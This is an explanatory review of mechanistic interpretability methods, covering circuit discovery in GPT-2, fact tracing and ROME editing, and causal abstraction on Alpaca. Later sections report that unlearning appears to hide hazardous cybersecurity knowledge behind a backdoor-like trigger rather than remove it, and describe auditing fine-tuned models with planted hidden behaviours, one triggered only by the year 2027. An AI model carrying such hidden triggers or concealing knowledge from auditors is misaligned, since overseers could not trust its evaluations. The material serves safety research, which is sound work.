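where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, while t is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30. The measured value was −3.16, so the model now preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". This is good evidence for what the S-inhibition heads do, because it predicts the size of the effect as well as its direction.

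The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Induction heads normally help to continue repeated sequences. If "B" followed "A" earlier in the text, they raise the score of "B" when "A" appears again. In this circuit, their output instead indicates the position of the first "John", so knowing what they do elsewhere would not have been enough to explain their role here.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to construct prompts they expected the model to get wrong. If the model picks out the subject by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the sentence where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so in 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.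 The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

The explanation covers only attention heads and leaves the MLPs' contribution unexplained. Removing any single MLP after the first did little damage, but removing all of them together left the model unable to do the task.

### Backup heads and redundant causes

To check for missing heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, were now writing the name. Path patching had revealed the name movers because it holds the other heads fixed, so these backups could not respond. A researcher who used only ablation might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

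As a simple example of the problem, suppose that heads A and B can each supply the name "Mary", and that the logit difference is 4 if at least one of them does.

| Heads left in place | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A and B | 4 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 4 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either head alone has no effect, so a search that ablates one head at a time would miss both.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two versions of this problem. In overdetermination, both causes act at the same time, like two rocks that hit a bottle together. In preemption, one cause acts and keeps the other from mattering, like a rock that breaks the bottle just before the second arrives. Backup heads are a case of preemption, as are Hydra effects, a form of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues described in 2023. Researchers can find preempted causes by removing the components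 they know about and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did.

Overdetermination is harder to detect because it offers no such starting point. Testing heads in combination soon takes a lot of computation, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller also recommends the opposite test, activating a component where it is normally inactive, which would reveal both heads in the example. It is unclear how often the problem arises. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and when one effect has several causes, their contributions usually add up. If A and B contributed 2 points each, removing either would reveal its contribution.

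Mueller also warns against reading a circuit diagram as a chain in which every component affects the output. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder rolling down, ducks and survives. The hiker survived because of ducking and ducked because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. In the same way, one component can influence a second that matters for the output and still have no overall effect on the output. Search methods that keep only components with an overall effect can therefore miss some that produce the intermediate steps. Mueller's example is a published circuit for continuing numbered lists, in which one important unit had no inputs. Measuring effects on that unit instead of on the final answer revealed earlier units that detect particular numbers and increasing sequences.

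### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of the backup heads, Wang and colleagues wanted more than a circuit that performs well by itself, so they proposed three criteria. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when every component outside C is fixed at its average over the three-name prompts, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of components K.

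- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K within C.
- **Minimality:** for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

In the two-head example, a circuit containing only A is faithful, because it and the model both score 4. But if A is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 4, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit containing both heads is complete. It is also minimal, because once B is gone, removing A lowers the score by 4.

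The published circuit had a logit difference of 3.10, which is 87% of the model's 3.56. Its 26 heads have 67 million possible subsets, too many to test them all for completeness, so the researchers tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small discrepancies. But a search that added components one by one to maximise the discrepancy found failures as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Every component met the minimality criterion, though some had an effect of only about 1%.

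A cruder circuit, with 13 heads and no backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's score. By that measure it is more faithful than the full circuit, which has twice as many heads. Tests on random subsets of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation includes everything the model can use, which matters if the missing parts become active on other inputs.

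### Automated search

Finding this circuit took a long series of manual experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a network of connections between heads and MLPs and tests each connection in turn, working back from the output.

1. Replace what passes along a connection with its value on an altered prompt.
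2. Measure how far the output probabilities now differ from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a chosen threshold, leave the connection out for good. Otherwise put it back.
4. Move on to the next connection.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the indirect object task, ACDC missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low.

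ACDC can also fail when causes are redundant. In the two-head example, it would discard whichever head it tested first, because the other still supplies the name, and then keep the second. The result would be faithful but incomplete and depend on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order changed the result.

Testing components individually is also slow. A model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects at once. If a component's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, and m is the measure of the output, then

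effect of the patch ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a′ − a)

The first factor is the gradient, or how fast m changes as a changes. The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats m as a straight-line function of a. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses these estimates to score every connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones as the circuit.

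The estimate fails where the response is far from linear. Attention weights often follow an S-shaped curve that flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head's attention score for a word is 6 on the original prompt, giving a weight of 0.998, and −2 on the altered one, giving 0.119. The true drop in weight is 0.88. But the slope of the curve at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the estimated drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02, and the search would overlook the head.

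Estimates can also miss a component whose effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the answer's score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. Overestimating the reduction by a tenth makes it 0.99, so the estimated total is only 0.01. The choice of measure also matters, because the KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed. Its gradient there is zero, so every estimate based on that gradient is zero too.

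Kramár and colleagues reduce these errors by calculating the change in attention exactly and by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked each time. They then check the highest-ranked components with real patching. Another remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the attention example, averaging over five evenly spaced points gives an estimate of 0.89, close to the true value of 0.88.

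### How much the result depends on the method

The 87% reported for the indirect object circuit depends heavily on how the rest of the model was switched off. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with other reasonable procedures and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score, and using activations from a single altered prompt instead of averages lowered it. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each used a different procedure.

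The circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but calculating the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that the second method also gave a higher score for the indirect object circuit. Scores varied widely from prompt to prompt, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

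They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task. One of their examples is a tiny transformer, built from a known program, in which one connection carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every prompt. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection seems essential, while patching from another prompt leaves it intact, so the connection seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the connection matters at all and patching tests only whether differences between prompts matter. For the same reason, someone who wants the indirect object circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all should use zeros, and someone interested only in the choice between names should use averages.

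Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether the search would find the same circuit twice. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a single connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. With attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. They then repeated the search on 100 random resamplings of the same prompts, for three tasks and three models. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.56. At that score, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

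Some of this instability may come from poor circuits, since inaccurate explanations are likely to disagree. The circuits from the resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average. A more troubling result comes from the task of choosing a later year in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Two settings of the search produced about equally accurate circuits, which differed from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts. One had 28 connections and the other 10, and they shared only 3. We cannot tell from accuracy or size which of them is the mechanism, which is the problem of identifiability in practice. Méloux and colleagues note that their comparison counts all connections equally, so a stable core could exist among the most important ones.

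A common benchmark makes it easier to tell whether new methods are improvements. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared search methods on the same prompts, with the same altered prompts for every method. They define the faithfulness of a circuit as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. To avoid favouring one circuit size, they calculate f for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. One score is the area under the resulting curve, which rewards components that help the model do the task. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which rewards a close match to the model, including components such as negative name movers that work against the right answer. The table gives the second score for the indirect object task, where 0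 is best.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Patching every connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Integrated gradients gave the best results on average across tasks. Patching every connection, which takes too much computation for the two larger models, did surprisingly badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts. The method also tests each connection separately, so it cannot predict the effect of removing many together.

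The low scores in the table are good evidence that these methods find relevant connections, but weaker evidence about circuits small enough for a person to read. The area is calculated over the share of connections kept, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections account for less than 1% of the range. ACDC's circuit for choosing a later year contained about 0.2% of the connections.

### Circuit discovery in 2026

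Recent search methods try to address this instability. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects vary both worked particularly well. There is still no agreed way to judge the resulting circuits. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable.

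Explaining a circuit is also harder to automate than finding one. An algorithm can list the connections, but someone still has to work out what each head does, such as copying names or detecting repeats. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that this step largely requires human analysis and introduces a benchmark for AI agents that attempt it.

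The indirect object circuit is now too well known to be a good test of interpretability agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's name movers and S-inhibition heads. GPT-5 also lists heads "reported for GPT-2-small" in earlier work, which it wrongly attributes to Anthropic. An agent that explains this circuit correctly may be recalling its training data, so researchers need unpublished circuits to test whether it can explain a new one.

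## Factual recall: finding where a fact is stored and trying to change it

Researchers who know which components cause an output might be able to control it by changing those components. Factual recall is a good test of this idea because a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" has one right answer. Researchers can look for where a model stores that answer, try to overwrite it there and check the result. Developers could use such edits to correct errors or delete dangerous knowledge.

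### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) searched for where facts are stored in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise in place of a second prompt. They added the noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model lost information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" fell. They then restored one activation at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the lost probability returned.

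Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The recovery peaked again in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where attention mattered more. This second peak was expected, because the network is about to produce its answer there.

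Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream while keeping the MLPs at that position fixed to their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This difference did not appear when they fixed attention instead. They concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

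Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates the peak in this model, so it is probably less sharp than these numbers make it look. Researchers also usually restore several adjacent layers at once, which makes the location less precise.

### Rewriting a fact with a rank-one edit

To test their account, Meng and colleagues tried to make a model respond as if the Space Needle were in Paris by changing one matrix, the second matrix W of an MLP. W turns the MLP's neuron activations into the vector that the MLP adds to the residual stream. They treated W as a memory that stores a value v for each key k, so that Wk ≈ v, where the key represents a subject and the value represents what the model recalls about it. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), has three steps.

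1. Find the key k\*. Run the model on texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the neurons' activations at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value v\*. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Replace W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

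Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the Space Needle now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output changes by (v\* − Wk\*) multiplied by

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

If s is 0.1 for another landmark, that landmark receives a tenth of the change. The matrix C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text, describes how keys normally vary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions that many keys share, which limits the damage to other memories.

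Meng and colleagues tested the edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built from false statements to which the model initially assigns low probability. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL. The first two columns show how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and the last shows how often it still gave the true answer the higher probability for similar subjects that the edit should not have affected.

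| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |

The edits also affected longer texts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in medicine.

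ROME worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts. But the second step searches for whatever vector produces "Paris", so a successful edit shows that this part of the network can control the answer, not that it held the original fact. The edits also work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "The Space Needle is in" doesn't change the answer to "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which needs a second edit.

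### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the layer where tracing locates an individual fact predicts where editing it works best. If it does, and tracing locates one fact at layer 5 and another at layer 17, editing layer 5 should work better for the first fact than for the second.

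They tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, on 652 facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they measured what share of the lost probability returned when they restored five adjacent MLP layers. They also applied ROME separately at nine different layers and scored each edit by the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises this probability from 2% to 80% scores 78/98, or about 80%.

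Many facts seemed to be stored outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and a related method edit, with some in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

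ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored edits on paraphrases and similar subjects, and when they used another dataset, GPT-2 XL, or a localisation method that sets activations to zero. They also tried editing tasks closer to what tracing measures, with the example prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

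| Task | Noise on the subject? | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | No | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing reversal | No | Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject |
| Fact erasure | No | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact amplification | No | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact forcing | Yes | Make "Spain" more likely |

Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Adding the tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance remained unexplained. The relation was clearest in the fact-forcing task, which resembles tracing most closely but has little practical use. The result on erasure matters more for safety, since knowing where a fact is stored should help with deleting it.

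### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from another. This could happen because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an MLP in layer 17 gives "Seattle" a lead of 4 points over "Paris". An edit to layer 6 that adds 10 points to "Paris" puts it ahead by 6 and changes the answer. Layer 17 still contributes its 4 points to "Seattle", so the edit has overridden the old fact without removing it.

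On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, partly because earlier evidence suggested that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps badly damage a model, so they find it puzzling that edits work across a wide range of layers. They leave the override explanation as a hypothesis.

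A near-zero correlation doesn't refute causal tracing. Tracing concerns where a model carries information about a fact during a normal run, which may not be where a change will alter the fact that the model expresses. Hase and colleagues make this point themselves, and they credit tracing with drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better on average.

The same reply weakens a common way of confirming explanations. Researchers often locate a component, change it and treat the change in behaviour as evidence that they found the right place. If locating a fact and editing it are different questions, a successful edit adds little support for the location, especially when nobody has tried the same edit elsewhere. A better test would compare edits at many places for each fact. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and two fairly small models, and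 they think interpretability will probably help with editing eventually.

### Does unlearning remove knowledge?

Barez and colleagues list knowledge editing among the safety applications of mechanistic interpretability. A related technique, unlearning, trains a finished model further so that it loses a whole body of knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and keeps the rest. Developers can check the result by asking the model questions about the subject. But if an edit can override a fact that is still present, a wrong answer may not mean the knowledge is gone.

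Shone and Dunlap examined this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), a study for the Anthropic Fellows Program, by comparing each MLP neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. An active neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. This vector is one column of the matrix that ROME edits. They interpreted neurons by the texts that activate them and the words their vectors make more likely. This method requires no labelled examples or extra training. It is feasible even for facts spread over many neurons because, according to Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), those neurons generally represent related concepts.

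The unlearning experiments used publicly available models and WMDP-cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, gives the main figures. The test has 1,987 four-option questions. When asked to choose a letter, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers also compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the four answers. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

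Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. They found that methods whose effects generalise, including some that looked very successful on the ordinary test, seem to work like a backdoor. As 新智元 explains, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal computation. With certain other methods, the answer seems to form partway through the network and later layers suppress it.

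Hiding dangerous answers still has some value because it stops the model from giving them to someone who simply asks. But a low score is not enough evidence for a developer to release a model on the grounds that it no longer has the knowledge. The results don't show that the knowledge was removed from the other nine models either, since a model can have knowledge that this ranking doesn't detect. Recognising correct answers also doesn't prove that a model could help with a real attack.

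### Comparing neurons to find hidden changes

Knowing what changed inside a model can be useful even when it doesn't show how to remove the behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also tested whether their comparison of neurons helps an auditor discover what fine-tuning has taught a model. According to 新智元, they used 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, such as believing planted falsehoods, and 10 fine-tuned controls. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, did not know what each model had learned. It examined each of the 58 models with hidden behaviours three times with each set of tools.

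| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus steering along the largest changes from fine-tuning | 61% |
| Both of these, plus information about neurons | 75% |

Each set of tools included the previous one, so information about neurons accounts for 14 points of the improvement and steering for the other 21. One model would discuss Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with information about neurons identified it in all three attempts. Fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons whose roles were fixed during the original training, which would explain why those neurons are informative.

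The researchers knew the right answers in advance, and another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the audits against descriptions of the training. Developers investigating an unfamiliar model would have no such descriptions. The method also needs the original model for comparison.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a different way to remove dangerous knowledge, in which developers train a model to store it in a known subset of parameters, then delete those parameters. They would not need tracing to locate the knowledge, but they would still have to check whether the model had stored some of it in other parameters.

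## Price comparison in Alpaca: matching a network to a written algorithm

Editing a fact can show that a part of a network is able to change an answer, but not what that part normally computes. A more demanding test starts from a written algorithm and checks whether changing the network's internal values has the same effect as changing the matching values in the algorithm. If it always does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it leaves out most of the detail but correctly describes which values affect which.

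In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied this test to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA, trained to follow instructions. Alpaca had to decide whether a price lies between two bounds. The method is easier to follow with simple addition.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone proposes that it uses this algorithm: compute S = x + y, then compute S + z. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the answer is 6. On (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the answer is 15.

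To test the proposal, a researcher takes (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, and replaces the base's S with the source's. The algorithm then gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher uses activation patching to copy the activation that supposedly holds S from the source run into the base run. If the network also outputs 12, its behaviour matches the algorithm's. Neither input normally produces 12, so the network can't have just repeated its usual answer to one of them.

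A single match is weak evidence. A network that added y and z first would also output 12 if its own intermediate sum were swapped, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 10) separates the two proposals, because swapping x + y still gives 12 but swapping y + z gives 16. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define the terms for this procedure.

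- An **alignment map** assigns each variable of the algorithm its own set of activations, without overlaps, and translates the values of those activations into values of the variable. It ignores any activations left over.
- An **interchange intervention** runs a base input while fixing chosen variables at the values they have on a source input.
- **Interchange intervention accuracy** is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

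In symbols, the accuracy over n pairs of a base b and a source s is

IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

where N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the same swap, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. If every source were identical to its base, the formula would only measure how often the network and the algorithm give the same ordinary answers.

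Researchers can get the translation by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. For (1, 2, 3), the value of S is 3, so whatever activation the network produces for that input stands for S = 3. If the network produced the same activation for another input with a different S, the proposed alignment would be wrong.

### Learning a rotation

A variable can be spread across several neurons that also hold other variables. For example, one neuron might hold S + 2z and another 2S − z. Later layers could then recover the answer, S + z, by adding three times the first value to the second and dividing by 5.

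| Activations | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 21 | 12 | 15 |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 21 | 3 | 13.2 |
| Base with the source's second neuron | 9 | 12 | 7.8 |
| Base with the source's S | 15 | 15 | 12 |

The network computes S, but swapping either neuron gives a meaningless answer. The network stores S along one direction in the space of the two neurons and z along a perpendicular direction. Rotating the axes to match these directions makes S a single coordinate, which a researcher can swap before rotating back.

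Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns such a rotation. If h_b and h_s are the activations from the base and source runs, the new activation is

h′ = Rᵀ[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_b + m ∘ Rh_s]

Here R is the rotation, m is a list of ones and zeros that marks the coordinates to swap, and ∘ multiplies matching entries. The search starts with an arbitrary R, makes many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions and adjusts R to bring the two closer together. The network's weights don't change.

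The original method required researchers to guess how many coordinates a variable occupies or to try different numbers. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation. Alpaca's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, so the rotation matrix R has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, entries.

### Four algorithms for the price task

Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca a price and told it to say yes only if the price was between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. With those bounds, the right answer is "Yes" for 3.50 dollars and "No" for 9.50. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They kept the bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because the model made errors with narrower or wider gaps.

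The researchers tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers could not distinguish between them. The table gives the highest accuracy the search reached at any layer and position it covered, and the approximate accuracy of a random rotation.

| Algorithm | What the network would have to represent | Learned rotation | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
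| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint between the bounds | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Whole bracket | Both bounds as a single value | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Two invented prompts show how a swap distinguishes these algorithms. In the base, the bounds are 3 and 8 dollars and the price is 2. In the source, the bounds are 4 and 7 and the price is 9. The right answer to both is "No". The source's price is above its lower bound, and if that result replaces the base's result, the lower-bound algorithm answers "Yes", because the base's price is below its upper bound of 8. Swapping in the source's midpoint of 5.50 leaves the answer at "No", since 2 is more than 2.50 away from it. Swapping in the source's whole bracket also leaves it at "No", since 2 isn't between 4 and 7.

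The two successful algorithms are compatible because the lower-bound algorithm also checks the upper bound, but does so in its final step without storing the result in a separate variable. The lower-bound algorithm's accuracy of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's 0.85 because a swap can sometimes correct an error. The results suggest that Alpaca finishes the comparisons by about layer 10, shortly after reading the price, and later copies the results to the last position, where it produces its answer. Each variable took up only 5–10% of the activation space.

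Wu and colleagues also tested the two-bound algorithm on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly. Accuracy was still 0.71, and the same layers and positions tended to score well. Alpaca may therefore use the same mechanism on these prompts but narrowly miss the right answer.

A search over millions of numbers can find meaningless patterns, so the most important evidence comes from testing a trained rotation on new kinds of prompt. A rotation trained only on the bounds 5.49 and 8.49 had an accuracy of 0.94, and it scored 0.95 when the researchers applied it unchanged to the bounds 2.51 and 5.51. Adding irrelevant text before the instructions, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", reduced the accuracy only slightly.

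They also ran the search on a LLaMA model of the same size with random weights, which could not do the task. The search reached up to 69% accuracy, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. It could also find directions that made the random model output "dog" and "give". But the accuracy fell to zero on every test with changed prompts.

These controls are good evidence that Alpaca compares the price with each bound. But even the best algorithm makes a wrong prediction for one swap in ten, and the researchers could only test algorithms they had thought of. A low score doesn't rule out an algorithm, because the network might represent the algorithm's variables in a way that no rotation can isolate.

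### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes to the network that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. In the addition example, S is 3 for both (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8). If an activation carries only S, replacing its value in the first run with its value from the second should leave the answer at 6. Where the hypothesis treats a connection as irrelevant, scrubbing replaces the values passed along it with values from random inputs. Scrubbing uses the written algorithm only to choose the replacements. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it never intervenes on the algorithm, so it doesn't establish which intervention on the algorithm corresponds to which intervention on the network.

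A false hypothesis can pass either test. Someone might claim that every activation carries the entire input and that all of it matters. This claim would pass scrubbing for any network, because scrubbing could replace an activation only with one from an identical input, which changes nothing. An interchange intervention could refute it by inserting an activation from a different input and comparing the result with the one the claim implies. Scrubbing also usually compares average outputs, so opposite errors can cancel out.

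Interchange interventions can miss errors in an algorithm when researchers swap only one variable at a time. Suppose a network checks five times whether a number is between 5 and 10 and takes a majority vote. The proposed algorithm checks twice whether the number is at least 5, twice whether it is at most 10 and once whether it is in the range, and answers "Yes" if at least four checks succeed. No single swap changes either one's answer, so the algorithm appears to match the network even though four of its five checks are wrong. Swapping two checks at once can show the difference. If the base number is 7 and both swapped checks fail, the network still has three votes for "Yes", but the algorithm has only three successes and answers "No". Scrubbing and newer interchange methods change several values together, so they would detect the mismatch.

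Both methods compare only final outputs, so neither can rule out invented steps that have no effect on the answer. An algorithm for addition could also compute x × y and discard the result. If a researcher matched this product to activations that the network ignores, every test would succeed.

### Dormant pathways

Some swaps change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when a method such as DAS swaps activations along a single direction.

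Suppose that two activations are (1, 0) on the base input and (−1, 0) on the source. The first number has no effect on later layers. The second can affect them, but it is 0 on both inputs, so swapping either number alone doesn't change the output. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 does. The source is lower than the base along this diagonal, and moving the base down to the same level subtracts 1 from both numbers, giving (0, −1). The swap uses a difference in the first number to change the second, which changes the output, even though in a normal run neither number both differs between the inputs and affects the output.

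Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. They expect such pairs to be common in MLPs. An MLP has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so many combinations of neurons have no effect on its output. In GPT-2 small, DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of names in the indirect object task, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little.

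They found the same problem with facts. A swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit of the kind ROME makes, so an edit can also work by activating a dormant pathway. This could explain why Hase and colleagues were able to edit facts in layers where tracing had not located them.

The same paper also reports a successful case. The researchers found a direction in the residual stream for the position of names, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the components that write and read it. They conclude that swaps along a direction are still useful but need this kind of additional evidence.

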